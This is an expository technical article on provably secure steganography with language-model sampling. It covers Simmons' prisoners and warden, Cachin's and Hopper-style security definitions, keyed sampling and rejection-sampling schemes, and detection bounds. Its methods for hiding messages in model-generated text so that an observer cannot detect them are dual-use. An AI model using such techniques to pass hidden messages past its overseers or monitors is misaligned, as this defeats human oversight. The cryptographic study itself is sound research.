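# Provably Secure Steganography by Sampling from a Language Model, and What It Means When the Cover Is a Weaker Model

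## Hidden messages and how a language model picks its words

Steganography is the ancient practice of hiding a message inside another that looks innocent, so that an observer has no reason to suspect it. *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, von Ahn and Langford, 2009) retells stories of Second World War prisoners and spies who wrote in invisible ink, or spelled out a message with the first characters of the sentences in a love letter. Postal censors responded by crossing out long strings of digits, and sometimes by deleting innocent-looking sentences at random. Today, the usual carrier for a message hidden in text is the output of a language model, a program that writes by repeatedly choosing the next word at random. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 148 methods and places the main shift from altering existing text to generating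 new text at about 2019.

Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, gave the standard statement of the problem in 1983. Two inmates, Alice and Bob, are planning an escape. They may write to each other, but the warden reads every letter and will put them both in solitary confinement if he finds a code or cipher. They have to settle their plan in letters that don't make him suspicious.

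Simmons's own version was narrower than the one later writers adopted, and it grew out of arms control. Simmons (1998) recalls in *The history of subliminal channels* that in 1978 the United States was considering a protocol that would let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The digital signatures that made the protocol trustworthy could also carry a couple of secret bits. In Simmons's 1983 version, the warden might therefore forge letters as well as read them, so the prisoners attach authentication codes and hide their secret messages inside those codes. Simmons explains in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* that, out of r bits of authentication, the prisoners can use some for secret communication and keep the rest as protection against forgery. Much of the later literature assumes a warden who only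 reads the letters.

The secret message is the *hiddentext*, and the innocent-looking letter that carries it is the *stegotext*. A *cover* is an ordinary letter that Alice might send if she had nothing to hide. The *cover distribution*, or channel, gives the probability of each cover, given what Alice has written so far. Hopper and colleagues use network traffic to show why the earlier writing matters. Each packet normally carries a sequence number one higher than the packet before it, so a run of packets with only odd numbers would alarm a warden, even though each packet looks normal on its own. Their warden knows the cover distribution, the hiding method and the past correspondence, and lacks only the key that Alice and Bob share. The formal definitions of "undetectable" assume a warden with this knowledge.

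Encryption makes a message unreadable to anyone without the key, but it doesn't hide that somebody has sent an unreadable message, and in the prison, that is enough for the prisoners to lose. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, gives the example of the one-time pad, a cipher whose output is perfectly random bits. The pad would hide messages perfectly if innocent letters were also random bits, but Cachin adds that no warden would let prisoners use it. Real censors behave similarly. *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic*, by Wu, Sippe and colleagues, reports that the Chinese firewall began to detect and block fully encrypted traffic in real time in early November 2021, although the protocols' designers had encrypted every byte so that the traffic would resemble nothing in particular.

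Watermarking also adds information to a text or picture, but it does so to mark where the work came from. The owner may say openly that the mark is there. An opponent then tries to remove the mark without ruining the work, whereas Simmons's warden wins as soon as he can tell that a hidden message exists.

### Drawing a token

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or spaces. Its vocabulary is a fixed list, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026, *The Token Not Taken*). Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token on the list, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into positive probabilities that sum to one. These probabilities form the *next-token distribution*. A sampler picks a token from this distribution and adds it to the text, and the model computes a new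 distribution for the next position.

A toy model with four tokens, a, b, c and d, is enough to follow most of the mathematics. If their probabilities at some point in a text are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, we divide the interval from 0 to 1 into pieces of those lengths. Token a gets 0 to 0.4, b gets 0.4 to 0.7, c gets 0.7 to 0.9, and d gets 0.9 to 1. We then generate a number u, called the *random draw*, uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and output the token whose piece contains it. If u is 0.62, the token is b. The probability that u lands in a piece equals the piece's length, so each token is drawn with its assigned probability.

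Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, compares u to a dart thrown at the segment and criticizes most expositions for not mentioning the throw. The model sets the lengths of the pieces before the throw, and the dart itself is "a plain uniform variable carrying no information about language". The order of the pieces is arbitrary. Many implementations instead use the Gumbel-max trick, which adds independent noise to every score and takes the largest total. Aboulalaâ proves that this yields the same distribution.

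If the draws are independent, a whole text also appears with exactly its probability under the model. That probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. If the same four probabilities held at two positions in a row, the text "ba" would appear with probability 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.12.

Deployed systems usually adjust the distribution before drawing a token. *Temperature* divides every score by a number T, which has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens more likely, and a temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. *Truncation* removes the unlikely tokens and rescales the rest. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, while top-p keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p. Aboulalaâ justifies truncation by pointing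 out that even if the implausible tokens together hold only 3 percent of the probability, a text of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain one, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on it.

Applied to the four tokens, the adjustments give the following values, with rounding. The last two columns measure how unpredictable the draw is.

| Adjustment | a | b | c | d | Entropy (bits) | Min-entropy (bits) |
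|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.85 | 1.32 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 1.56 | 0.91 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 1.96 | 1.62 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Top-p, p = 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0 | 1.53 | 1.17 |

The adjusted distribution is the one that matters for hiding messages. If innocent text comes from top-k sampling with k = 2, a single c in Alice's letter proves that the letter was produced another way.

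### Entropy, and the distance between two distributions

*Entropy* is the average number of bits of unpredictability in a draw. A token of probability p contributes log₂(1/p) bits when it appears: 1.32 bits for a, 1.74 for b, 2.32 for c and 3.32 for d. Weighting each figure by the probability of its token gives

0.4 × 1.32 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.1 × 3.32 ≈ 1.85 bits.

Four equally likely tokens would give 2 bits, the most that four tokens can.

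*Min-entropy* depends only on the probability of the most likely token, and here it is log₂(1/0.4), or 1.32 bits. It measures how well somebody can do with a single guess. In this case, somebody who always guesses token a is right 40 percent of the time. Min-entropy is never larger than entropy. A distribution with one dominant token and a long tail of rare ones can have fairly high entropy and still be very easy to guess.

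In real text both quantities change from word to word. In *Meteor*, Kaptchuk, Jois and colleagues (2021) tracked the entropy of GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, and found that it varied wildly and occasionally came close to zero. In their example, a sentence about the largest carnivore of the Cretaceous has just reached the word "Tyrannosaurus". A model trained on encyclopedia entries will almost certainly continue with "Rex", so the choice of that word can hide almost no information.

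Comparing stegotext with cover requires a second kind of measure. Suppose Alice turns her hiddentext into random-looking bits and encodes two bits in each token, with 00 for a, 01 for b, 10 for c and 11 for d. Bob can read the bits directly from the text. But each token appears a quarter of the time, whereas a appears 40 percent of the time in innocent text and d only 10 percent.

*Total variation distance* is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. For Alice's scheme, it is half of 0.15 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.15, or 0.2. If the warden sees one token, and stegotext and cover were equally likely beforehand, this distance limits his chance of guessing correctly to (1 + 0.2)/2, or 60 percent. He reaches that limit by accusing Alice whenever the token is c or d.

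*KL divergence*, also known as relative entropy, measures the gap in bits. For a cover distribution P and a stegotext distribution Q it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x)/Q(x)),

where the sum runs over all tokens x. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Alice's scheme has a divergence of about 0.154 bits, which is simply the 2 bits of a uniform choice minus the 1.846 bits of entropy in the cover. Cachin connects the measure to the statistics of testing one explanation against another. Each token the warden reads favours "cover" over "stegotext" by log₂(P(x)/Q(x)) bits, a negative number when the token points the other way, and the KL divergence is the average over innocent text.

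This evidence adds up over many tokens. If the four probabilities stayed the same at every position, 100 innocent tokens would give the warden about 15 bits of evidence of innocence on average, a likelihood ratio of roughly 40,000 to 1. So a warden who can do little better than guess from one token can still detect the scheme reliably from a page of text.

KL divergence depends on direction, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Measured from Alice's stegotext to the cover, it is 0.176 bits instead of 0.154, and it becomes infinite if the stegotext can contain a token that the cover never does. By Pinsker's inequality, as stated in *Dynamics and Inference for Voter Model Processes* (2022), the divergence in natural-logarithm units is at least twice the square of the total variation distance. If the KL divergence is very small, then no test the warden invents can tell stegotext from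 cover much better than guessing.

### Pseudorandomness and the free draw

Computers seldom use truly random numbers for sampling. They use a deterministic algorithm whose output behaves like random numbers, so, as Hydari and Iqbal point out, repeating a run with the same starting state under the same conditions produces the same text. Cryptography needs a stricter version of this algorithm, called a *pseudorandom generator*. *STEAD* (2026), a paper on a stegosystem for diffusion language models, defines it as stretching a short secret seed into a longer string. It is also essential that no efficient observer can tell the string from truly random bits.

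The word "efficient" is necessary there because a warden with unlimited computing time could try every seed. A 128-bit seed can supply 100 draws of 32 bits each, or 3,200 bits, but 128-bit seeds can produce only 2¹²⁸ of the 2³²⁰⁰ possible strings.

A *pseudorandom function* takes a secret key and an input, and returns bits. To an observer who lacks the key, the outputs look like those of a function picked at random, even if he chooses the inputs. Alice and Bob could use token positions as inputs, so that both get the same draw for the 57th token from the key and the number 57, without computing the first 56 draws. Hopper and colleagues note that pseudorandom functions exist if and only if one-way functions do, which are easy to compute and hard to invert. The existence of one-way functions is a widely believed assumption in complexity theory.

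Ordinary sampling requires only that the number u be uniform and independent of the earlier draws. Values of 0.62 and 0.48 both give b, so the reader sees no difference between them. Alice can therefore construct u from her hiddentext.

She cannot use the hiddentext unchanged. In the common ASCII code the lowercase letters have the numbers 97 to 122, which as fractions of 256 lie between 0.37 and 0.48, so her letter would consist only of a's and b's. If she first flips each message bit where the matching pseudorandom bit from the shared key is 1, the result looks random to everyone but Bob and can take the place of u. Her earlier scheme also began with random-looking bits, but it used them to select the token directly and ignored the probabilities. Here the bits choose a point on the interval, and the lengths of the pieces determine which token that point falls in.

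*Shifting-Merging* (2025) uses a similar method, adding a shared random number to a number derived from the message. If the shared number is truly uniform, the result is also uniform between 0 and 1, so each token appears with exactly the probability the model gives it.

Bob has the same model, so he can cut the interval into the same pieces. Kaptchuk and colleagues observe that steganography would be trivial if he could work out the exact number used to pick each token, because he could then read off the disguised bits and undo the disguise with the key. But when he sees b, he learns only that the number was between 0.4 and 0.7.

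## What it means for a hidden message to be undetectable

Bob can decode a letter only if the warden lets it through. The literature has two main definitions of when a letter is safe from the warden. Cachin's definition compares the distribution of the stegotext with the cover distribution and doesn't limit the warden's computing power. Hopper, Langford and von Ahn define safety using a game against a warden with limited computing time.

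### The warden as a statistician

Cachin's definition, first published in 1998, treats the warden's task as a hypothesis test. The warden must decide whether a letter is innocent and follows the cover distribution P, or was produced by Alice's scheme and follows the stegotext distribution Q. Q averages over whatever the warden cannot see, most importantly the key. A scheme is *ε-secure* if D(P‖Q), the KL divergence from cover to stegotext, is at most ε, and *perfectly secure* if the divergence is zero.

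To see why this limits the warden, consider the two mistakes he can make. Let α be the probability of a false alarm, in which he accuses Alice over an innocent letter, and let β be the probability of a miss, in which he passes a stegotext. His verdict depends only on the letter, plus perhaps some coin flips of his own, and no such processing can increase the KL divergence between two distributions. The verdict has just two values, "accuse" and "pass", so we can write out its divergence in full:

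α log₂(α/(1 − β)) + (1 − α) log₂((1 − α)/β) ≤ D(P‖Q) ≤ ε.

Every test the warden can use satisfies this inequality. In Alice's crude scheme, each of the four tokens appears a quarter of the time. If the warden accuses her whenever he sees c or d, his false-alarm rate is 0.3 and his miss rate is 0.5, so the left side is about 0.119 bits. The token itself carries 0.154 bits of evidence on average. His test loses the difference because it doesn't distinguish c from d, or a from b.

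If the warden tolerates no false alarms, α = 0 and the inequality becomes β ≥ 2^(−ε). When ε is 0.001 for the whole letter, he misses at least 99.93 percent of stegotexts. If he accepts false alarms on 5 percent of innocent letters, he still catches fewer than 6 percent of stegotexts, and he would catch 5 percent by accusing one letter in twenty at random.

When ε is zero, the inequality forces 1 − β to equal α, so the warden accuses Alice exactly as often when she is hiding something as when she isn't. The derivation doesn't depend on how he reaches his verdict, so neither intelligence nor computing power helps him. Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2023) write in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* that perfect security makes detection impossible by either human or statistical analysis.

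A scheme can achieve zero divergence, and *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (Ryabko and Ryabko, 2008) gives a simple example. Suppose the four-token model has the same probabilities at every position and the draws are independent. Alice draws two tokens in the ordinary way. If they differ, she puts them in alphabetical order to send a 0 and in reverse order to send a 1. If they are the same, she sends them unchanged and hides nothing. In innocent text, "ab" and "ba" each have probability 0.12, and they have the same probability in Alice's text if the hidden bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

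This scheme uses no key, so the warden can read the hidden bits as easily as Bob can. But he finds only a string of random bits, as he would in an innocent letter. The scheme depends on a strong assumption about the cover. Ryabko and Ryabko extend the method to sources whose next symbol depends on a limited number of earlier ones, but they do not think that natural-language texts fit any simple model of this kind.

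### From perfect to computational security

The example works only if the hidden bits are as random as fair coin flips, and the bits of an escape plan in ASCII are not. Alice can fix this by encrypting the plan with a one-time pad, which is a shared string of truly random, rather than pseudorandom, bits as long as the plan. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues use the same step to turn any message into uniformly random bits before hiding it.

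Long pads are inconvenient, a problem cryptographers faced long before steganographers did. Berndt (2017), in *New Results on Feasibilities and Limitations of Provable Secure Steganography*, recalls that Shannon's 1949 definition of secure encryption assumed attackers with unlimited resources. Goldwasser and Micali later weakened the definition to cover only attackers with limited computing power. *Randomness Efficient Steganography* (2009) offers both kinds of guarantee with a single stegosystem. Under the information-theoretic guarantee, the length of the shared key limits the length of the message. For longer messages, the scheme uses a pseudorandom generator, and the guarantee then holds only against wardens with limited computing power.

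The change gets the worst possible score on Cachin's measure, but the score doesn't reflect Alice's danger because it doesn't account for how much computation the warden would need. Suppose that a 128-bit seed determines every random draw in Alice's letter, and that the warden already knows what message she would hide. At most 2¹²⁸ different letters can carry that message, while innocent letters of 1,000 tokens, at 1.85 bits of entropy per token, are spread over roughly 2¹⁸⁵⁰ possibilities. Alice's scheme could produce almost none of these, so D(P‖Q) is infinite. But to exploit this, the warden would have to try every seed, which would take about 10²² years at a billion seeds per second.

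In the literature, "perfect" security usually means that the text has exactly the cover's distribution *if the input bits are truly random*. Ryabko and Ryabko note that the one-time pad produces such bits, while the output of a modern stream or block cipher only looks random to an efficient observer. A scheme described as perfectly secure is therefore only computationally secure when it uses a short key.

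### The chosen-hiddentext game

Hopper and colleagues published their definition in 2002 and revised it in the 2009 journal version. Their *channel* is a probability distribution over the whole sequence of documents that Alice might ever send to Bob, where a document can be a packet, an email or a single token. After a history h, the next document follows the conditional distribution C_h, which for a language model is the next-token distribution. In the 2002 version, every bit also carries a timestamp, since a warden might notice when Alice sends her emails even if the words look normal. The channel must also stay a little unpredictable, because otherwise Alice could have no choices in which to hide a message. In the 2009 version, this means that every stretch of a certain length must have at least a set amount of min-entropy.

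A stegosystem has an encoder, which turns a key, a hiddentext and a history into a sequence of documents, and a decoder, which recovers the hiddentext with only a negligible chance of error. The warden then plays this game against it:

1. A referee picks a random key K and secretly chooses one of two machines.
2. The warden submits a hiddentext m and a history h, both of his own choosing.
3. The stegotext machine returns the encoder's output for K, m and h. The cover machine ignores the content of m and returns innocent text of the same length, drawn from the channel after h.
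4. The warden repeats this as often as his budget allows, and then outputs 1 if he thinks he has the stegotext machine, or 0 if he doesn't.

His *advantage* is

|Pr(he outputs 1 with the stegotext machine) − Pr(he outputs 1 with the cover machine)|.

Against Alice's crude scheme, a warden who accuses her whenever c or d appears has an advantage of 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 from a single token. This advantage equals the total variation distance between the two distributions.

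The *insecurity* of a stegosystem is the largest advantage of any warden who runs for at most t steps and submits at most q hiddentexts totaling l bits. Hopper and colleagues call the system (t, q, l, ε)-secret if its insecurity is at most ε. A system is computationally secure if every efficient warden's advantage is negligible in the key length k, meaning that for every constant c, the advantage is below 1/kᶜ once k is large enough.

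Alice only needs to draw the next document in her current conversation, but the warden may draw from the channel after any history he likes. Hopper and colleagues even allow him a device that computes the exact probability of a history. He also knows the method and the past correspondence, and he chooses what Alice hides, so only the key and the referee's choice of machine are hidden from him.

The definition lets the warden choose the message because a real warden could plant a rumour that Alice is bound to pass on, and then look for it. Letting him choose also means that the definition protects the message's content as well as its existence. If letters that hide "tonight" and letters that hide "tomorrow" are both indistinguishable from innocent ones, they are indistinguishable from each other.

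A more serious objection is to the assumption that the warden knows the channel. Nobody knows the exact distribution of holiday photographs, for example. Berndt describes work by Liśkiewicz, Reischuk and Wölfel in which neither the sender nor the warden knows the exact cover distribution, and regards this as a more realistic model of practical steganography. Assuming that the warden knows the distribution is more plausible for language models. If Alice's cover is the output of a published model, the warden can download the model and compute the same probabilities she does.

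Even this warden cannot detect a hidden message by its length, because the cover machine copies the length of the stegotext. A scheme that needs a 40,000-word letter to say "tonight" can therefore pass the game, though an actual prison warden might be suspicious if Alice's letters became that long.

Some encoders keep a *state*, typically a counter that Alice and Bob both advance with every message. The warden may not make the encoder use the same state twice. Without this rule, he could submit one message twice with the same history and state. An encoder that takes all its randomness from the key and the counter would return the same text both times, whereas two innocent 20-token letters from the four-token model match about three times in a hundred billion. The rule is fair because a careful sender can keep a counter from repeating.

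Security proofs in this framework usually follow one pattern. If the stegosystem uses a pseudorandom function, the proof replaces it with a truly random one and shows that the stegotext then has exactly the cover's distribution, so every warden's advantage is zero. If some warden does better against the real system, we can run him as a subroutine and use his verdict to tell the pseudorandom function from a random one. "Provably secure" therefore means "as secure as the pseudorandom function". Berndt points out that the subroutine needs samples from the channel, so the function has to stay secure against somebody who has such samples. With a public language model, this adds no further assumption, because anyone can already run the model.

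### Does undetectable steganography need one-way functions?

Hopper and colleagues also argue that the definition can be satisfied only if one-way functions exist. They argue that this holds even for a much weaker kind of security, in which the warden sees a single text and a randomly chosen message and has to decide whether the text hides that message.

Suppose a scheme has a 128-bit key and a hiddentext of 128², or 16,384, random bits. If the scheme is secure, no efficient observer can distinguish the pair (stegotext, hiddentext) from a pair made of an innocent text and an unrelated hiddentext, even though the two pairs can differ greatly in entropy. In the innocent pair, the hiddentext adds its full 16,384 bits to the entropy of the text. In the stegotext pair, it adds hardly more than 128 bits, because anyone who has the stegotext needs only the key to recover the hiddentext. If the two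 texts have about the same entropy, the stegotext pair has over 16,000 fewer bits of entropy than the innocent pair.

An algorithm whose output passes for something with more entropy is called a *false entropy generator*. Håstad and colleagues showed how to build a pseudorandom generator from one, and pseudorandom generators exist only if one-way functions do. If the two texts differ in entropy, the process that produces the lower-entropy text is already a false entropy generator.

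The argument depends on the hiddentext being much longer than the key. A one-time pad uses a key as long as the message, so short messages can have an information-theoretic guarantee without assuming that one-way functions exist.

The conclusion is often repeated as "steganography is cryptography", which is wrong as a general statement. Berndt finds three faults in the proof. First, Hopper and colleagues put no limit on the sender's running time, so the generator built from the encoder may not be efficient. Second, a false entropy generator is supposed to be a deterministic function, but theirs sometimes returns random samples from the channel. Third, their generator needs access to the channel, which an ordinary cryptographic algorithm doesn't have. Limiting the sender's running time fixes the first fault, and Berndt thinks randomized primitives can get around the second. The third is harder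 to fix. Hopper and colleagues do state their theorem "relative to an oracle" for the channel, meaning that it applies to algorithms that can sample from the channel on request, but readers who quote the slogan tend to drop that condition.

*Provable Secure Universal Steganography of Optimal Rate* (Berndt and Liśkiewicz, 2016) uses the first gap to build a stegosystem that is secure on any channel with enough min-entropy, without any unproven assumption. The sender obtains its pseudorandomness by brute-force computation, which takes far longer than any efficient warden can run.

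*Hard Communication Channels for Steganography* (2016) shows that the slogan also fails when senders must be efficient. The counterexample is a channel of digitally signed messages, such as signed email. Alice can draw as many samples as she has time for, but she doesn't have the signing key. To hide a few bits in each document, she can sample until a message happens to encode them. Hiding many more would take exponentially many samples, so she would have to send a signed message she has never seen, which means forging a signature. Berndt and Liśkiewicz use a signature scheme that is secure if any signature scheme is, and conclude that efficient steganography at a high rate on this channel would imply that one-way functions do *not* exist.

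The original claim fails in general, but a weaker version holds for covers that can be sampled efficiently. For such a cover, an efficient, secure and reliable stegosystem with a good rate yields an encryption scheme, and therefore one-way functions. The encryption scheme runs the stegosystem on simulated cover and uses the stegotext as the ciphertext. Berndt and Liśkiewicz state the theorem for covers that don't depend on the history, but the same reduction works with a language model if every ciphertext starts from the same prompt.

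### A secure scheme contains a sampler

Hopper and colleagues also prove a second necessary condition, that a sender without outside access to the channel must be able to imitate it efficiently. Given any history, the sender, Alice, can run the encoder with a random key and a random message and keep the first document of its output. If an efficient observer could tell this document from a real draw from the channel, a warden could use the same observer to catch Alice. This procedure is therefore an efficient sampler for the channel, up to differences that no efficient observer can detect.

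I think this is the more useful of the two results, because it shows that the difficulty lies in imitating the cover. A program that hides messages in emails indistinguishable from Alice's own, without her help, can also generate emails like hers. If nobody knows how to write a program that generates such emails, called a sampler, then nobody knows how to build the stegosystem either, however good its cryptography. Hopper and colleagues conclude that a designer can concentrate on the sampler, since a secure scheme will include one anyway.

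Alice could avoid the condition by acting as the sampler herself, writing several candidate sentences by hand. Hopper and colleagues warn against relying on this. Their proofs assume perfect sampling, which includes independent draws and the ability to return to an earlier point in the conversation and draw again. A person asked for ten independent replies to the same letter may well avoid repeating herself, and a warden could exploit that. With a language model, Alice can draw repeatedly from the same prompt without earlier draws affecting later ones, which is a large part of its appeal as a cover.

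### What the guarantee depends on

Under either definition, a text is undetectable only for a particular cover, secret, class of wardens and number of messages. Changing one of these can easily break a sound scheme.

Suppose that Alice's stegotext has exactly the distribution of the four-token model at temperature 1, while everyone else in the prison writes with the same model at temperature 0.5. The proof is still correct, but it assumes a cover distribution that nobody else uses. Each token of her text gives the warden about 0.11 bits of evidence against her on average. After 100 tokens he has about 11 bits, or a likelihood ratio of roughly 2,000 to 1. Alice has the same kind of problem if her model only approximates the way people write.

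Von Ahn and Hopper remark in *Public Key Steganography* (2004) that secure steganography without a shared secret is impossible in the information-theoretic models, where the warden has unlimited computing power. The token-swapping scheme of Ryabko and Ryabko has no key, but it assumes that the hidden bits are random before the scheme starts. In practice, Alice needs a secret at that earlier step to make a meaningful message look random to such a warden. Suppose she skips the one-time pad and hides 20 characters of plain ASCII, stored as eight bits each. Every eighth bit is then a 0. The warden can read the hidden bits from the order of the tokens without a key, and finds 20 zeros where an innocent letter would have them about once in a million times.

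With the pad back in place, the scheme is perfectly secure against a warden who only reads. But if he swaps two unequal tokens in one pair before passing the letter on, he flips one bit of the message, with or without the pad. In ASCII, one flipped bit can turn a 6 into a 7. If Bob then arrives at the fence at seven, an hour after Alice, the warden learns that the letter carried a hidden message, which he could not have learned by reading it. Berndt defines stronger games for this kind of warden, who may also send his own texts and observe how the decoder responds, and a proof of security against passive wardens does not carry over to these games.

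An imperfect guarantee weakens as Alice sends more letters. Divergences add up across independent letters, so 0.001 bits per letter becomes 10 bits after 10,000 letters. A warden who tolerates no false alarms must miss at least 99.93 percent of stegotexts if he sees one letter. If he sees 10,000 letters from the same sender, the bound guarantees only that he misses about 0.1 percent of such senders. In the computational setting, Berndt cites a bound under which q suspect letters have at most q times the insecurity of one. If the insecurity is 2⁻⁴⁰ for one letter, it is at most about 2⁻²⁰ for a million. A divergence of zero stays at zero however many letters Alice sends, provided that she uses fresh pad for each. If she hides the same 100 bits twice with the same pad, each letter on its own still has exactly the cover's distribution, but the order of the unequal pairs in the two letters matches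 100 times in a row.

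## Hiding bits when the sender can only draw samples

The token-swapping scheme of Ryabko and Ryabko needs a cover whose draws are independent and always follow the same probabilities. Alice can drop both assumptions if she can sample from the cover, even if she doesn't know any of its probabilities. The cover could be video from a camera pointed at a complicated scene, or text from a commercial language model whose next-token probabilities are private. Cryptographers call such a cover a *black box*.

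The method is *rejection sampling*. Alice and Bob agree on a function that assigns a bit to every possible token. To hide a 1, Alice draws a token, and if its bit is 0, she discards it and draws again. Bob recovers the bits by applying the same function to the tokens he receives, so he doesn't need to run the model. Hopper and colleagues trace the idea to Anderson and Petitcolas, who described a similar protocol but noted that nobody knew which properties would make it provably secure. Its security depends largely on how many times Alice may redraw.

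### Two draws at most

In the one-bit scheme of Hopper and colleagues, Alice and Bob share a key and a counter. A pseudorandom function takes the key, the counter and a token, and returns a bit. Because the counter changes at every position, token a may stand for 0 at one position and for 1 at the next. To hide the bit m, Alice does the following:

1. She draws a token. If its bit is m, she sends it.
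2. If its bit is wrong, she draws a second token and sends that one, whatever its bit.

The proof that her text keeps the cover's distribution is very short. Replace the pseudorandom function with a truly random one, and let P(x) be the probability of token x. Whatever token Alice draws first, its bit is right with probability 1/2, so she sends x as her first draw with probability ½P(x). In the other half of cases she sends the second draw, which is independent of the first draw and of the function, and this is x with probability P(x). Together,

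½P(x) + ½P(x) = P(x).

The argument works for every token and for both values of m, so the scheme is as secure as the pseudorandom function.

Alice pays for this in errors, because her second token may carry the wrong bit. The first token is right half the time. If it is wrong, the second can be right only if it is a different token, and then it is right half the time. The chance of success is therefore

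½ + ¼ × Pr(the two draws differ).

In the four-token model, two draws agree with probability 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30, so they differ with probability 0.70 and the receiver reads the correct bit with probability 0.675. A more varied cover helps only a little, since the probability of reading the correct bit never exceeds 0.75.

Hopper and colleagues correct the errors by sending each bit many times and having Bob take a majority vote. At a success rate of 0.675, Alice needs about 40 tokens to send one bit with 99 percent reliability. An efficient error-correcting code spread over a long message does only somewhat better. Dedić, Itkis and colleagues (2008) calculate in *Upper and Lower Bounds on Black-Box Steganography* that even the best cover needs about five documents per hidden bit. The same calculation for the four-token model gives about 11 tokens per bit. Each token has 1.85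 bits of entropy, of which the scheme uses about 5 percent.

### Why Alice can't simply keep drawing

The obvious improvement is to redraw until the token's bit matches the hidden bit. Suppose Alice does this with a fixed, public function that maps token a to 0 and the other three tokens to 1. Her hidden bits are random, so half of them are 0, and she sends a for each of those. Token a then makes up half of her text instead of 40 percent, and the other three share the remaining half in their old proportions.

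The KL divergence from cover to stegotext is about 0.03 bits per token, roughly a fifth of that for Alice's crude scheme, so the warden needs about five times as much text to catch her. He doesn't need the key, because he only has to count how often the public function returns 0. More generally, for covers that don't depend on the history, Dedić and colleagues show that the total variation distance for one document is exactly the bias of the function, and that over many documents it grows at least roughly with the square root of their number.

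Stopping at two draws fixes even this scheme. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024) proves that the output keeps the cover's distribution even when the function is biased, if the hidden bits look random. In the example, Alice sends *a* with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 when she hides a 0, and with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 when she hides a 1. The average is 0.40, which matches the cover. The proof is the same as before, except that the coin flip now comes from the hidden bit instead of the function.

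The bits Alice hides must look random, but she also needs an error-correcting code, and ordinary codes put patterns into the bits. The simplest code, for example, repeats each bit 40 times. She can mask the encoded bits with fresh pseudorandom bits, but she and Bob must then keep a counter synchronized. The codes in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* need no counter because their output already looks random to anyone without the key.

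Unlimited redrawing is still unsafe with a new keyed function at every position. Each token now has an equal chance of getting either bit, but the tokens with the right bit divide the whole probability among themselves. When a has the wrong bit, its 40 percent goes to the others, whereas only 10 percent does when d has the wrong bit. Suppose Alice sends an ordinary draw when all four tokens have the wrong bit, which happens in one case in sixteen. Averaged over the sixteen possible assignments, a then appears about 33 percent of the time instead of 40, and d about 15 percent instead of 10. The divergence is about 0.026 bits per token, nearly as large as with the fixed function.

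The one-bit scheme in the original 2002 paper redrew in this way, and Dedić and colleagues report that Kissner, Malkin and Reingold found the flaw in its analysis. The two-draw scheme replaced the one-bit scheme.

The bias comes from repeats, because once Alice has rejected a draw, she rejects it every time it comes up again. Dedić and colleagues therefore have her flip fresh coins to decide whether to accept anything she has already drawn for the same position. Every draw then has the same chance of acceptance, regardless of its value or the draws before it, so the one she accepts is distributed like an ordinary draw. But Bob can't tell when Alice has accepted a repeat, and in those cases he usually reads the wrong bits.

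### The price of each further bit

Once repeats are handled, Alice can hide several bits at once. The one-block scheme of Hopper and colleagues treats a passage as a single document, and its function returns w bits per passage instead of one bit. Alice draws passages until the function returns the w bits she wants to hide. A random passage matches with probability 1 in 2ʷ, so she needs about 2ʷ draws. For repeats, she also gives the function a count of how often she has drawn that passage, which has the same effect as flipping coins.

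Suppose each passage is 20 tokens long and comes from the four-token model, which gives it a min-entropy of about 26 bits. To hide 8 bits, Alice draws about 256 passages, or 5,120 tokens, and sends one passage of 20 tokens. A repeat spoils fewer than one passage in 350,000, by the bound that Dedić and colleagues prove for a very similar scheme. To hide 16 bits in one passage, she has to generate about 1.3 million tokens. She generates far less text if she splits a longer message into blocks. A 16-byte message takes sixteen 8-bit blocks, so she generates about 82,000 tokens and sends 320.

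With longer passages, Alice can also ignore counters and repeats. Dedić and colleagues show that the plain redrawing scheme, which is unsafe for single tokens, becomes safe when the cover has enough min-entropy that she almost never draws the same passage twice. For l passages, the warden's advantage from repeats is at most about l² × 2²ʷ⁻ʰ, where h is the min-entropy of a passage. For the sixteen 20-token passages, this bound is roughly 0.2, which is too large to be useful, but with 50-token passages it falls to about 2⁻⁴².

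Dedić and colleagues prove that the number of draws must grow exponentially in w for any secure and reliable scheme whose only information about the cover is its samples and its min-entropy. Such a scheme must make at least about 2ʷ/(2e), or 0.18 × 2ʷ, draws per document. To see the idea for a single document, suppose the sampler's outputs are fixed in advance as a list. Bob's decoder assigns one message to each document, so the first N documents on the list can stand for at most N of the 2ʷ possible messages. If Alice stops after N draws, the chance that she has found a document for a randomly chosen message is at most N/2ʷ.

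This reasoning assumes that Alice sends only documents she has drawn, but she might save effort by composing one herself. To rule that out, Dedić and colleagues choose a cover that is uniform over a random subset of all possible documents. If the subset contains half of them, any document Alice invents has at least an even chance of falling outside it, and a warden who knows the subset will catch her. A completely random subset would take too long to describe to an efficient warden, so they generate it from a short seed that the warden has and Alice doesn't.

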